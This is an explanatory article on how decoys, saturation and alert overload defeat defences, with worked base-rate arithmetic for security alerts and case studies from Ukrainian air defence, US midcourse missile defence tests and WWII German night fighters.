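# Decoys, saturation and attention exhaustion in AI-assisted defensive systems

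## How a defence sorts threats, and three ways to overload it

Decoys, saturation and attention exhaustion are three ways to defeat a defence by giving it too much to deal with. The defence may be an air-defence battery, a team that reads computer-security alarms, or software that checks what an AI agent is doing. The attacker does not have to hide the real attack if the defenders use up their missiles, time or attention on something else.

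On the night of 11–12 July 2025, Russia launched 597 drones at Ukraine. The Ukrainian Air Force counted 339 Shahed-type attack drones, which carry explosive warheads, and 258 decoys, or 43% of the total (Euromaidan Press, *ISW*, 2025). A decoy is an object or event made to look like a threat so that the defence spends effort on it. The decoys Russia launches usually carry no warhead, although Euromaidan Press' *Russia equips decoy Gerbera drones with explosive payloads* describes charges of up to 5 kg in some of them. The mix that night was typical of the campaign. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counted 5,131 launches in that month, about 40% of them decoys.

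### From detection to action

Defences of this kind all follow the same five steps. They detect something, classify it, rank it against everything else waiting, decide on a response, and act.

In an air-defence battery, a radar picks up an echo and the software opens a track, a record of one object's position, motion and assigned identity. Software or an operator then classifies the object as an attack drone, a missile, a friendly aircraft or a flock of birds. The crew ranks the tracks by where each object seems to be heading and how soon it will get there. An officer, or a program following rules an officer has set, then decides whether to launch an interceptor.

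A security operations centre (SOC), the team that investigates an organisation's computer-security alarms, follows the same steps with log records instead of radar echoes. Detection software scans the records and raises an alarm on the suspicious ones. A queue orders the alarms by apparent severity. An analyst opens one, decides whether it indicates an intrusion, and if so disconnects a machine or locks an account. People in both fields use the medical term triage for the middle steps, deciding which detected objects or alarms get a closer look or a response, and in what order.

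The chain handles fewer items at each step. A computer can scan a million log records in a day with very little computation per record, but an analyst can investigate only a limited number of alerts in a morning, and a launcher holds only a limited number of interceptors. Each later step can keep up only because the step before it has discarded most of what it received. All three failures arise from this dependence, at different points in the chain.

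Decoys attack classification. A decoy that the defence cannot tell from a real threat passes to the later stages and uses up the same resources a real one would. Frontliner's *Over 8,000 drones a month* reports that Ukrainian air-defence systems cannot distinguish decoys from attack drones, and puts the price of a Gerbera, a common decoy, at $2,000 to $3,000, against $50,000 to $70,000 for a Shahed. Decoys can also distort the next step, ranking. Kyiv Post's *Russia Fits Fake Missiles on Shahed Drones to Mislead Ukrainian Defenses* describes real attack drones that carry mock-ups of air-to-air missiles. The mock-ups make these drones look like more important threats than they are, and the communications specialist Serhii Beskrestnov expected many interceptor units to go after the same "important" target at once.

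Saturation overloads a defence's capacity by sending more targets in a given time than it can process or engage, and it needs no deception. A battery that can engage ten targets in the time available will let two through if twelve arrive, even if the crew has identified all twelve correctly. In air defence, real threats that get through are called leakers.

Attention exhaustion is a loss of accuracy or speed in the people who rank threats and make decisions, caused by too many alarms, most of them false or unimportant. It can happen even when the crew has time to handle every alarm. A guard who has walked out to the same fence for nothing on forty nights may not bother on the forty-first. Saturation ends when arrivals slow down, but a crew may keep distrusting alarms after the false ones have stopped.

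It matters which failure has occurred, mostly because the remedies differ. A better classifier would help against decoys but not against a salvo in which every missile is real. More interceptors would help against that salvo but would not restore an operator's trust in the alarm. In practice attackers mix the methods, and decoys are often just the cheapest way to saturate a defence. RUSI's *Four Years On*, a survey of the air war by the London defence institute, describes Russian strikes that open with hundreds of attack drones and decoys "to probe and saturate" the defences before the cruise missiles arrive.

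### Distraction on purpose, and overload that nobody planned

Most overload is not caused by an enemy. Hospital monitors sound alarms when sensors come loose, and security software flags administrators doing their jobs. In other cases, an enemy sets out to distract the defence. Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *WAR & SANCTIONS* (2025) describes one new Russian drone as both a reconnaissance aircraft and a decoy "to expose and overload" air defences.

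Accidental and deliberate false alarms behave differently over time, though a crew may look equally swamped by either. The causes of accidental ones don't adapt to the defence, so engineers can study them, find a fault such as a loose sensor, and expect the fix to hold. An attacker who sends false alarms on purpose chooses their number and appearance, watches how the defence responds, and times them to coincide with the attack that matters. Evidence from accidental overload can therefore show how people and machines behave under load, but it probably understates what an attacker could do with the same load.

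A case between these two is the attacker who adds nothing and uses the overload already there. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) repeats advice from a 1948 source on electronic alarms that an intruder should go in during normal operating hours, because guards used to false alarms will respond more laxly if an alarm goes off. Axelsson also warns of a slower trick against software that learns what normal behaviour looks like, in which an attacker misbehaves a little at a time until the software treats the misbehaviour as normal.

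### Hits, false alarms and the threshold

A detector's hit rate is the share of real threats that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. The base rate is the share of all events that are real threats. Precision is the share of alarms triggered by real threats. The threshold is the score above which the detector raises an alarm.

Many detectors score each event by how suspicious it looks, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which an event is flagged. Real attacks tend to score higher than harmless events, but the two groups overlap, so a clumsy administrator can look more suspicious than a careful intruder. Lowering the threshold catches attacks that scored just under it, but also flags every harmless event in that range. Raising it reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. At the lowest threshold the detector flags everything, so its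 hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%. Axelsson gives the example of a rule that calls anything with a large red nose a clown, which finds every clown but also flags Rudolph the reindeer.

Engineers plot this trade-off as a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. A detector that flagged events at random would sit on the straight diagonal, where each extra point of hits brings an extra point of false alarms. A useful detector sits above the diagonal. Changing the threshold only moves the defence along its existing curve, and raising the curve requires a better detector or better information about each event.

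### Why rare threats make the false-alarm rate the limit

A detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate can both look excellent while nearly all of its alarms are false. The reason is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for turning "how likely is an alarm, given a threat?" into "how likely is a threat, given an alarm?" Write *b* for the base rate, *h* for the hit rate and *f* for the false-alarm rate. Then

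precision = (*b* × *h*) / (*b* × *h* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The numerator is the share of all events that are threats and set off an alarm. The denominator adds the share that are harmless but also set off an alarm.

Axelsson introduces the rule with a medical test. The test is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people, and one person in 10,000 has the disease. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. Among 10,000 people, the one sick person almost certainly tests positive, but so do about a hundred healthy people. Most people guess far too high because they forget how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

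Axelsson then applied the rule to a small computer installation with a few tens of workstations, one security officer who probably has other duties, and 1,000,000 log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each touching ten records, give a base rate of 20 in a million. Even if the detector never misses, its false-alarm rate must fall to 1 in 100,000 before two-thirds of its alarms are real. With a more realistic hit rate of 70%, 58% of its alarms are real at the same false-alarm rate.

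The main point of the argument is that precision depends much more on the false-alarm rate than on the hit rate. Raising the hit rate from 70% to 100% raises precision from 58% to 67%, but letting the false-alarm rate rise tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, cuts precision from 58% to about 12%. When *b* is tiny, nearly all events are harmless, so false alarms dominate the formula's denominator unless *f* is also tiny. As a rule of thumb, half the alarms are real only when the false-alarm rate is as small as the base rate times the hit rate. To reach that level, a defence that looks for one event in 50,000 needs a detector that wrongly flags fewer than one in 50,000. Axelsson compared this standard with published tests of the time and found that several detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times too high, although a few came close.

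Two decades later, Robert Erbacher of the US Army Research Laboratory revisited the argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022). Erbacher applied a false-positive rate of 0.37%, typical of published machine-learning detectors, to a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, or about 120 million packets an hour. That would produce about 443,000 false alarms an hour. At twelve alarms per analyst per hour, reading them would take about 37,000 analysts on every shift. The calculation is deliberately crude because it counts single packets, whereas a real system would group them into sessions and merge duplicate alarms. Erbacher grants that sessions are less of a problem, but grouping would have to remove nearly all of the 443,000 alarms before a human team could cope. Erbacher also complains that researchers often assume, without testing it, that analysts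 can skip the obvious false alarms.

Axelsson's argument is weakest on how people respond to alarms. A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 would give the small installation about 100 false alarms a day (counting each group of ten records as one event) and a precision of around 2%. Axelsson thought that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off. But at Erbacher's rate of twelve an hour, one full-time analyst could read nearly all of them in a working day. The limit here is therefore trust rather than capacity, and Axelsson had no experiments on trust from computer security, only studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and similar plants. How low precision can fall before people stop responding is an empirical question. The answer also depends on the stakes, since a crew may accept fifty wasted checks to catch one missile but not to catch one stolen password.

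The base-rate problem arises during long watches, when almost nothing that crosses the screen is hostile. It does not carry over directly to the middle of an air raid. On the July night in Ukraine, more than half of the drones were real attack drones, so a crew that fired at every one would have been right 57% of the time. The difficulty that night was a shortage of interceptors.

### A worked example

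A monitoring system might see 1,000,000 events a day, of which 20 are hostile. If its detector catches 90% of the hostile events and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, it raises 18 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, a precision of 1.8%. If the team can read 200 alarms a day, roughly the work of two analysts, and picks them at random, it finds three or four of the hostile events on average.

Accuracy, a common measure, is the share of all events that a detector labels correctly. This detector's accuracy is 99.9%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.998%, because it would be wrong only about the 20 attacks. Erbacher objects to accuracy because it gives the same weight to correctly ignoring a harmless event, which is worth nothing, as to catching an attack. Erbacher also found researchers using "false alarm rate" for several different quantities. Some mean the share of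 harmless events flagged, which is 0.1% here, while others mean the share of alarms that are false, which is 98% here.

Now an attacker adds 5,000 decoy events, harmless in themselves but shaped to resemble attacks, and the detector flags half of them.

| | Ordinary day | Day with decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Events | 1,000,000 | 1,005,000 |
| Hostile events | 20 | 20 |
| True alarms | 18 | 18 |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 3,500 |
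| Precision | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Real attacks found in 200 alarms, on average | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| Chance that the 200 contain no real attack | about 2% | about 35% |

The detector still flags 18 of the 20 real attacks, so a test of its hit rate would show no change. But those 18 alarms are now mixed in with many more false alarms, and the team would have to read nearly 700 alarms a day to find as many attacks as before.

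The decoys make up only half a percent of the traffic, but they do damage because they resemble real attacks. Each decoy has a one-in-two chance of raising an alarm, compared with one in a thousand for an ordinary event. If the attacker had sent 5,000 ordinary events instead, the detector would have flagged about five of them and precision would have stayed at 1.8%. A higher threshold would prevent many of the false alarms, but the more closely the decoys resemble real attacks, the more real attacks the detector would also miss.

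Random reading is a pessimistic assumption, since a real team works from the top of a ranked queue. Good ranking would recover many of the 18, provided that the decoys do not rank just as high. The assumption that analysts recognise every real alarm they open, however many alarms they have already read that day, is too optimistic. If tired analysts dismiss three in ten of the real alarms they open, the average catch on the day with decoys drops from 1.0 to 0.7.

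## Decoys: why missile defences struggle to tell warheads from imitations

The decoy events in the worked example did damage because the detector flagged half of them. A defence against nuclear missiles may have to respond to every decoy it cannot rule out, because one warhead that gets through can destroy a city. Telling real threats from decoys and debris is a classification task that missile engineers call discrimination. A credible object is any object that the defence cannot rule out as a threat.

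The United States protects its territory from intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) with the Ground-based Midcourse Defense system (GMD), which has 40 interceptors in Alaska and four in California. Each interceptor carries a kill vehicle that destroys the warhead by steering into it. The collision happens in space, midway through the missile's flight, where decoys work best.

### Why light and heavy objects fly alike in space

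An ICBM's engines burn for three to five minutes. The warhead then coasts through space for 20 to 30 minutes, along with the spent last stage, scraps of the rocket and anything else the missile has released. *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022, revised February 2025), an American Physical Society study of US defences against North Korean missiles, calls this collection the threat cloud.

Gravity accelerates every object equally, whatever its mass, so with no air to slow them, a balloon and a warhead that leave the missile at the same speed and in the same direction follow the same path. Measuring that path with radar, however precisely, cannot reveal which object is heavier.

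That changes when the objects reach the atmosphere. Air slows a falling object at a rate of

deceleration = (*ρ* × *v*² × *C* × *A*) / (2 × *m*)

where *ρ* is the density of the air, *v* the object's speed, *C* a number that depends on its shape, *A* its frontal area and *m* its mass. If a balloon has the size and shape of a warhead but a hundredth of its mass, the air slows it a hundred times as sharply at the same height and speed. The balloon falls behind and the warhead keeps going.

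This happens very late, which leaves the defence little time. The air begins to have an effect at an altitude of about 100 km, when the warhead is moving at more than 7 km a second and has less than a minute left to fly. The American Physical Society estimates that the atmosphere strips away light decoys only in the last ten seconds or so.

A defence that waits until the objects re-enter the atmosphere can therefore measure their mass well, but it has very little time to use the measurement. Its interceptors must start close to the target, so it can protect a city or a military base but not a whole country. GMD's two sites are supposed to cover the entire United States, and the long coast through space may leave time for more than one attempt. But GMD has to pick its target while the light and heavy objects are still flying together.

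### Copies, varied objects and disguised warheads

The most obvious decoy is a copy of the warhead. It only has to match the warhead in what the defence's sensors measure at that distance, chiefly radar reflection and heat. *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense*, a history from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls this approach imitation. It distinguishes close replicas from "traffic decoys", which resemble the warhead less closely but come in much larger numbers.

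An attacker can also release decoys that all differ from one another in radar reflection, temperature and motion, instead of decoys that imitate the warhead. The warhead then doesn't stand out, because every object looks different from the rest.

In a third method, antisimulation, the attacker disguises the warhead to look like a decoy. This removes most of the difficulty of making a good copy, because the attacker can choose decoys that are cheap to make and change the one real warhead to match them. Even a perfect record of what a bare warhead looks like would not help the defence, since no object in the cloud looks like that.

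The kill vehicle's own sensor has limited ability to tell warheads from decoys. Wright (2019), in *Decoys Used in Missile Defense Intercept Tests, 1999-2018*, explains that the sensor sees every object as only a point of light until a second or two before impact. It records each point's brightness in several wavelength bands and how that brightness fluctuates. Software compares these readings with stored predictions of how the warhead and the other objects should look. By the time the sensor can make out shapes, it is too late to steer towards a different object. Even an advanced kill vehicle that could accelerate sideways at four times the force of gravity would shift its path by only about 20 metres in the last second, and the objects may be hundreds of metres or even kilometres apart.

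The method works as long as the stored predictions of how objects will look are right. In a war, the attacker decides how the objects look and has good reason to make them differ from the predictions.

### The argument from 1968 to 2025

The physicists Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe brought the problem to a wide public in *Scientific American* in March 1968, when the Johnson administration was planning a missile defence called Sentinel. They argued that an attacker could get past it with light decoys, clouds of radar-reflecting wire, and high-altitude nuclear explosions that blind radars. The American Physical Society still counts such explosions among the countermeasures within North Korea's reach.

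Two decades later, the designers of President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative had not solved the problem. An Army Science Board panel that reviewed the plans in 1989 noted that telling warheads from decoys would depend on "hoped-for detectable differences" in the objects' emissions, shapes and motions.

The best-known technical case against midcourse defence is *Countermeasures* (Sessler, Cornwall and colleagues, 2000), a report by eleven scientists for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to the Nautilus Institute's summary, *Countermeasures to the Proposed US National Missile Defense System*, the report argues that a country that can build a long-range missile, a compact warhead and a re-entry vehicle can also build a wide range of countermeasures. The report analysed three of them in detail, including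 a nuclear warhead hidden among balloons, and found that each would defeat the fully deployed system. It assumed a stronger defence than the United States later built, with more of the high-resolution radars that are best at telling objects apart.

The Pentagon replied that its critics had not seen enough data to judge. According to StrategyPage's *Strategic Weapons* (2000), a short item on a military news site, officials accepted that a decoy could imitate some features of a warhead but argued that it could match all of them only if it had a real warhead's size and weight. This argument is reasonable for decoys that copy a warhead, but weaker for antisimulation, where no decoy has to match a bare warhead.

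The next major review was by JASON, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, which studied discrimination at the request of Congress. It had full access to the information it needed from the Missile Defense Agency, which develops the system. The full report is secret, but the Federation of American Scientists reported the release of a summary in October 2016. The summary, *MDA Discrimination* (2010), concludes that an attacker with reasonable time, money and expertise can in principle field countermeasures that the defence cannot handle "at any reasonable marginal cost", meaning the cost of coping with one more decoy, or one better decoy.

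JASON was more cautious, writing that much remained to be learned about how feasible and effective such countermeasures were in practice. It advised the defence to aim at making them difficult, costly and uncertain for the attacker, a more modest goal than defeating them outright.

JASON's summary also explains why the agency was slow to adapt. In 2006 a group of outside scientists, working first without inside knowledge and then with it, overturned several long-held assumptions about discrimination. The agency accepted their findings and started new programmes, but it had already bought expensive hardware and signed contracts that suited the old assumptions. JASON recommended that an independent agency design countermeasures and, where warranted, fly them against the system.

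The American Physical Society tested the argument against an attack by a single North Korean ICBM or a salvo of ten. It concluded that GMD could not be expected to work reliably over the next 15 years against anything beyond the simplest attacks by a few unsophisticated missiles, and that telling warheads from decoys remained an unsolved problem. Its report also describes a June 2024 test of what North Korea claimed was a missile with three warheads and a decoy. South Korean video suggests that the test failed, but the attempt shows that North Korea is interested in such missiles.

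Some of these four documents share contributors, so they are not fully independent confirmations. Garwin wrote the 1968 article with Bethe and worked on the 2000 report, and Steve Fetter, who co-wrote the 2000 report, sat on the American Physical Society's panel. JASON's summary probably deserves the most weight, since the agency under review sponsored the study and gave JASON access to its files.

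### What the intercept tests used as decoys

GMD's flight tests could in principle have settled some of this. In 1997 and 1998 the programme flew two kill vehicles past a cluster of objects, without trying to hit any, to record how they appeared on the sensor. The kill vehicle could not distinguish some of the objects from the mock warhead. Wright, then co-director of the Union of Concerned Scientists' security programme, found that later tests left out the difficult decoys and used ones that were easy to tell from the warhead.

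Wright's record covers 18 intercept tests between 1999 and 2017. Leaving aside those that broke down early or failed to release their decoys, it comes to this:

| Tests | Decoys | Appearance beside the mock warhead |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 and January 2000 | One large balloon | About six times as bright |
| 2001 (two tests) | One somewhat smaller balloon | More than three times as bright |
| March and October 2002 | One large balloon and two small ones | Large one several times as bright, small ones a half to a third as bright |
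| 2006 and 2007 | None | – |
| 2014 | Apparently two | The agency rated the sorting task near its minimum level |
| 2017 | Apparently one | Much dimmer |

The kill vehicle also received a description of the objects in advance. An accident during a test in July 2000 showed why that description mattered. A decoy balloon failed to inflate properly while a television crew was filming, and Ronald Kadish, who ran the missile-defence programme, said that the decoy would not look as expected and that this was "a problem for the system that we didn't expect". The test never showed how serious the problem was, because the kill vehicle failed to separate from its booster.

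Other test conditions also helped the kill vehicle. In one 2001 test, the objects lay almost in a line as it approached, so all of them stayed within its narrow field of view until late in the flight. In 2017 the mock warhead spun steadily and gave a constant signal, whereas a tumbling one would have flickered. Wright concluded that the tests did not show that GMD could pick out a warhead in a real attack.

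This criticism is easy to overstate, because the tests were mainly meant to show that one small object could hit another in space at a closing speed of more than 7 km a second, and engineers sensibly start with an easy target. Even so, the interceptors destroyed their targets in only 11 of 20 tests since 1999, by the American Physical Society's count. The sorting task also changed little over two decades, which is harder to defend. As of 2021, no GMD flight test had included what the Pentagon calls complex countermeasures.

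### The case for the defence

*Missile Defense System (MDS)*, a chapter of the fiscal year 2025 report by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, finds that GMD has demonstrated it can defend the United States against a small number of missiles with "simple countermeasures". The finding applies when all of the system's sensors are supporting GMD.

The word "simple" limits this verdict and makes it more compatible with the critics' than it first appears. DOT&E also reports that flight tests, ground tests and simulations have covered too few realistic countermeasures, debris scenes and attack sizes, and that adversaries develop threats faster than the agency develops targets to represent them. In fiscal year 2024, the agency cut the funding for an end-to-end simulation of the system. DOT&E says nobody can fully assess the system's effectiveness without one.

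The sensors are improving. In June 2025 the new Long Range Discrimination Radar in Alaska tracked a target representing an ICBM and passed on the data, which GMD used to simulate an intercept. A satellite sensor meant to sort objects in all phases of flight is in development. More sensors, observing for longer and from different angles, should be harder to fool all at once. The National Academies recommended a similar approach in 2012, but with several shorter-wavelength radars, which pick out finer detail. The American Physical Society considers the Alaskan radar a compromise that suits less sophisticated threats.

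CSIS makes a different case for the defence, arguing that good decoys are much harder to build than the critics suggest. By 1978 the United States had spent $1.9 billion (about $9.4 billion in 2024 dollars) on its main programme for penetrating missile defences. The first set of penetration aids for the US Navy's Polaris missile took nearly three years to deliver and then proved unsuited to the Soviet defence it was meant to beat, partly because its decoys were too small for Soviet radars to detect.

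Soviet engineers had mixed results as well. In 1961 they flew three early countermeasures against their own experimental defence. Its chief designer, Grigory Kisunko, recalled that the operators identified the inflatable decoys, that a second device failed to open and that new radar tactics overcame a jammer. Kisunko had an interest in promoting his system, and staff at the laboratory that built the countermeasures recalled that officials received their work more favourably than his account suggests.

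CSIS argues that the largest cost is testing whether a decoy works. An attacker has to guess how the defence's sensors and software will respond, and the defence can change its software without telling anyone. CSIS calls this a cat-and-mouse game "against an invisible cat". Flight tests also let the other side watch and collect data.

These are good reasons to doubt that any country with an ICBM automatically has effective decoys. But the American and Soviet planners wanted high confidence that their decoys would work, and a weaker country might settle for much less if its aim is to deter an attack. The American Physical Society adds that an attacker could test some disguises adequately on the ground, out of sight. American planners eventually preferred to put several real warheads on each missile, which did not make the defender's task any easier.

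Another way to deal with decoys is to destroy the missile before it releases them. That is part of the plan for Golden Dome, the layered missile shield that grew out of an order by President Trump in January 2025. In *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, a Heritage Foundation essay, Peters argues for satellites that can fire at a missile while its engines are still burning, backed by more ground-based interceptors and by short-range defences around important sites, so that if one layer misses, the next can try. Peters wants 1,500 to 2,200 interceptors in orbit, and wants the layers together to be able to stop at least a hundred nuclear missiles.

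Orbiting interceptors keep moving, so only a few are near the launch site at any time. The American Physical Society estimates that a defence would need at least 1,600 of them to have one in range of a single Hwasong-18, North Korea's solid-fuel ICBM, and about 16,000 for a salvo of ten. Peters's orbital layer would therefore be about large enough for one such missile. The other missiles in a salvo would release their warheads and decoys, and the later layers would have to tell them apart. Peters does not discuss how they would do this.

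### Scuds that made their own decoys

CSIS also points out that American-built defences have shot down Russian missiles over Ukraine that carried countermeasures. That is real evidence from combat, but it has little bearing on balloons in space, because Patriot, the main American system in Ukraine, intercepts missiles inside the atmosphere, after the air has removed light decoys. Heavy decoys are still there at that point, as Patriot crews found in the 1991 Gulf War.

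Iraq fired a longer-range version of the Soviet Scud missile at Israel and Saudi Arabia. According to JASON's summary, these missiles tended to break apart as they re-entered the atmosphere, and the debris and wobbling flight were "inadvertent but effective countermeasures" against Patriot. Pieces of a missile body are much heavier than balloons, so they do not drop behind the warhead as quickly. Poor workmanship had given Iraq some of the countermeasures that the superpowers spent billions on.

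Patriot's performance was bitterly disputed. During the war, President George H. W. Bush said that Patriots had intercepted 41 of the 42 Scuds they had engaged. A House of Representatives committee later found little evidence that Patriot had hit more than a few Scuds, and some reason to doubt even those hits. The American Physical Society goes further and says that the system failed almost completely. Success was hard to judge partly because, from the ground, an interceptor exploding near a missile that is already breaking up looks much like a successful interception.

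### What each credible object costs

Suppose a missile releases one warhead and nine decoys, and the sensors cannot tell them apart. The defence then faces ten objects that could each be the warhead. Suppose also that each interceptor has an 80% chance of destroying the object it aims at, and that each fails independently of the others.

With 20 interceptors, the defence can fire two at every object. The warhead survives only if both miss, a chance of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so the defence succeeds 96% of the time. With ten interceptors, it can fire one at each object and succeeds 80% of the time. With five, it can cover only half the objects, and its chance of success falls to 0.5 × 0.8, or 40%. If the sensors had identified the warhead, the defence could have fired all five at it, with a 99.97% chance of success.

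| Interceptors | Ten credible objects | Five credible objects | Warhead identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 80% | 99.97% |
| 10 | 80% | 96% | over 99.99% |
| 20 | 96% | 99.8% | over 99.99% |

Ruling out half of the objects helps as much as doubling the number of interceptors, so even partial discrimination is valuable. But the defence may rule out the warhead by mistake. If there is a 5% chance of that, sorting ten objects down to five still raises the chance of destroying the warhead from 80% to about 91% for a defence with ten interceptors. With plenty of interceptors, it is safer to shoot at everything. For a defence with 20, sorting would lower the chance slightly, from 96% to about 95%.

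Assuming that interceptors fail independently makes the defence look more effective than it is. As the American Physical Society points out, extra shots do not help if the interceptors share a design flaw or cannot identify the warhead. Suppose that the 80% figure includes a one-in-ten chance of a fault that makes every interceptor fail. Two shots per object then give an 89% chance of interception instead of 96%, and the chance cannot exceed 90% however many interceptors are fired.

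The defence could use fewer interceptors by firing one at each of the ten objects, checking which ones survived, and firing again only at those. On average two would survive, so the defence would use 12 interceptors to get the same 96%. This method requires enough time for a second round of shots and a reliable way to confirm hits. GMD has never been tested this way, and the satellite sensors for confirming hits were not designed to tell whether the destroyed object was a warhead or a decoy.

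The American Physical Society expects operators to fire four or five interceptors at each object they cannot identify as a warhead or a decoy. With 44 interceptors, GMD would run out after eight to eleven objects. Against a salvo of ten single-warhead missiles without decoys, it could fire four interceptors at each warhead. If each shot had an 80% chance of success, GMD would have a 98% chance of stopping all ten. If each missile also released nine convincing decoys, GMD would face 100 credible objects with 44 interceptors, and would stop three or four of the ten warheads on average.

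GMD's present interceptors cost about $70 million each, so every decoy that stays credible costs the defence $280 million to $350 million. This helps to reconcile JASON with CSIS. CSIS is mostly describing the fixed cost of developing a decoy and proving that it works, which can be very high, while JASON is describing the cost of each additional decoy once the design works. The attacker pays for development only once, but the defence has to pay for interceptors for every object in the cloud. Future interceptors that carry several kill vehicles should lower the cost per shot, but they will not make the objects easier to tell apart.

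### Features that are costly to fake

A feature helps the defence identify a warhead only if the decoys lack it, and an attacker will give the decoys any feature they can easily add. Brightness is therefore a poor feature to rely on. The defence could use it to tell the balloons from the warhead in the intercept tests because the testers had chosen balloons of a different brightness.

Mass is a better feature for telling warheads from decoys because a missile can lift only so much. Each kilogram of decoy replaces a kilogram of something else or shortens the missile's range. A decoy that slows down in the air as a warhead does must usually be heavy for its size. According to CSIS, American engineers looked for ways round this, so how hard mass is to fake is a matter of degree. The cost of faking a feature should be compared with what the defence spends on each response. A feature that adds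 $1 million to the price of a decoy will not put off an attacker if the decoy draws $280 million worth of interceptors.

The feature must also be hard to remove from the real threat. Antisimulation works because an attacker can change a warhead's appearance in space quite freely. But to make a heavy warhead slow down like a balloon, the attacker would have to give up some of the speed or payload that makes it dangerous. The best evidence of a threat therefore tends to come from the features it needs to do harm. A decoy drone with no explosives can look just like an armed one on radar because radar does not measure what is inside.

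Mass is the hardest feature to fake, but its effect shows only in the last seconds of flight, whereas appearance can be observed for most of it. A defence that relies on mass must either act very quickly once that effect appears or commit some of its interceptors earlier, on weaker evidence.

An attacker can still overwhelm a defence that reliably tells warheads from decoys. In the 1960s, American planners found that decoys and chaff (radar-reflecting wire) were bulky and could roughly triple the weight of a missile's payload. Adding another warhead cost about as much as adding a good decoy and was more certain to work. Once a convincing decoy costs as much as a real weapon, an attacker may as well send the real weapon, and the defence then has too many targets even if it can identify every warhead.

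## Saturation: when more arrives than the defence can engage

Three numbers give a rough estimate of how many targets a defence can engage before they get past it.

### How many engagements fit into a raid

A channel is the equipment and crew that deal with one target at a time, such as a radar guiding a missile or a pilot steering an interceptor drone. If *c* is the number of channels, *T* the time for which the raid stays within reach, and *s* the time that one engagement ties up a channel, then

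maximum number of engagements = *c* × *T* / *s*

A defence with four channels, a ten-minute window and one-minute engagements can engage 40 targets. Suppose each engagement succeeds 85% of the time.

| Raid | Real weapons engaged | Real weapons stopped | Leakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 real weapons | 30 | 25.5 | 4.5 |
| 80 real weapons | 40 | 34 | 46 |
| 40 real weapons and 40 decoys, no sorting | 20 | 17 | 23 |
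| 40 real weapons and 40 decoys, perfect sorting | 40 | 34 | 6 |

Up to the 40th arrival, each extra weapon adds 0.15 leakers on average. After that, each one adds a whole leaker because no channel is free to engage it. Better interceptors would help only a little. Against 80 real weapons, raising their success rate from 85% to 95% would cut leakers from 46 to 42, while doubling the number of channels would cut them to 12.

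Once the defence has no spare channels, adding decoys gets more real weapons through than spending the same money on more real weapons. Forty real weapons alone would produce six leakers, and adding 40 decoys would raise that to 23. At the prices Frontliner gives for Russian drones, 40 decoys cost about as much as two Shaheds, which would have added only two leakers. But decoys add no leakers while the defence has spare channels. If ten real weapons and ten decoys arrive, the defence engages all 20 and an average of 1.5 real weapons get through, the same as without the decoys.

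The attacker can also shorten *T* by flying the weapons closer together. If the 30 weapons in the first raid pass within five minutes instead of ten, the defence can engage only 20 of them, and 13 get through instead of 4.5. In the slower raid, the defence also has ten engagements left over, enough for a second shot at the survivors. With those second shots, fewer than one weapon would get through on average.

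The formula is crude. Real defences have several layers, weapons don't arrive evenly, and a crew under pressure may take longer over each target.

### The German night-fighter line

The Luftwaffe's night defences in the Second World War came close to the simplest case, with *c* equal to one. From 1940 General Josef Kammhuber built a belt of radar-controlled zones, or boxes, that eventually ran from Denmark to France. In each box a long-range radar picked up approaching bombers. A precise radar then tracked one bomber while another tracked one German fighter. A controller compared the two tracks and directed the pilot by radio until the bomber came into view. Each interception took about ten minutes, so a box could manage about six an hour.

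That was enough while British bombers flew singly, on routes their crews chose, over several hours. British intelligence worked out how the boxes operated, and the Royal Air Force (RAF) began to send its bombers through in a dense stream. On the night of 30–31 May 1942 more than 1,000 bombers set out for Cologne, with 90 minutes allowed for the attack. A box could attempt nine interceptions in that time, so even if the stream had crossed ten boxes, the Germans could have attempted only about 90.

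The RAF lost 41 aircraft that night, about 4% of the force, some of them to guns and collisions. Bombing in a stream remained dangerous, partly because Kammhuber extended the belt so that bombers had to cross more boxes. Between March and July 1943 the RAF lost nearly 5% of the bombers it sent against the Ruhr.

On the night of 24–25 July 1943, British crews flying to Hamburg dropped bundles of paper strips backed with aluminium foil. The strips were about 27 cm long, half the wavelength of the German precision radars, so they reflected the radars' signals strongly, and a falling bundle returned an echo like a bomber's. The bomber stream was already sending more aircraft through each German defensive box than it could handle, and now controllers could not tell which echoes to follow. The RAF lost 12 of 791 aircraft, or 1.5%.

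Saturation lost much of its effect when the Germans stopped relying on the boxes to control their fighters. Controllers instead broadcast the position of the whole stream to many fighters at once, and pilots found their own targets, later with a new airborne radar whose wavelength the foil did not affect. The stream's density now worked against the bombers, because a fighter that got into it found one target after another. On the moonlit night of 30–31 March 1944, the RAF lost 95 of the 795 bombers it sent to Nuremberg, about 12%.

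### Interceptor stocks and the cost of a shot

A defence with free channels can still run out of interceptors. If it has *N* interceptors and fires *k* at each target, it can engage at most *N*/*k* targets, however good its radars are. Channels become free again within minutes of a raid, but replacement interceptors arrive only as fast as factories make them and allies supply them. A battery that receives 20 interceptors a week and fires two at each missile can sustain ten engagements a week, even if its channels could handle 40 in ten minutes.

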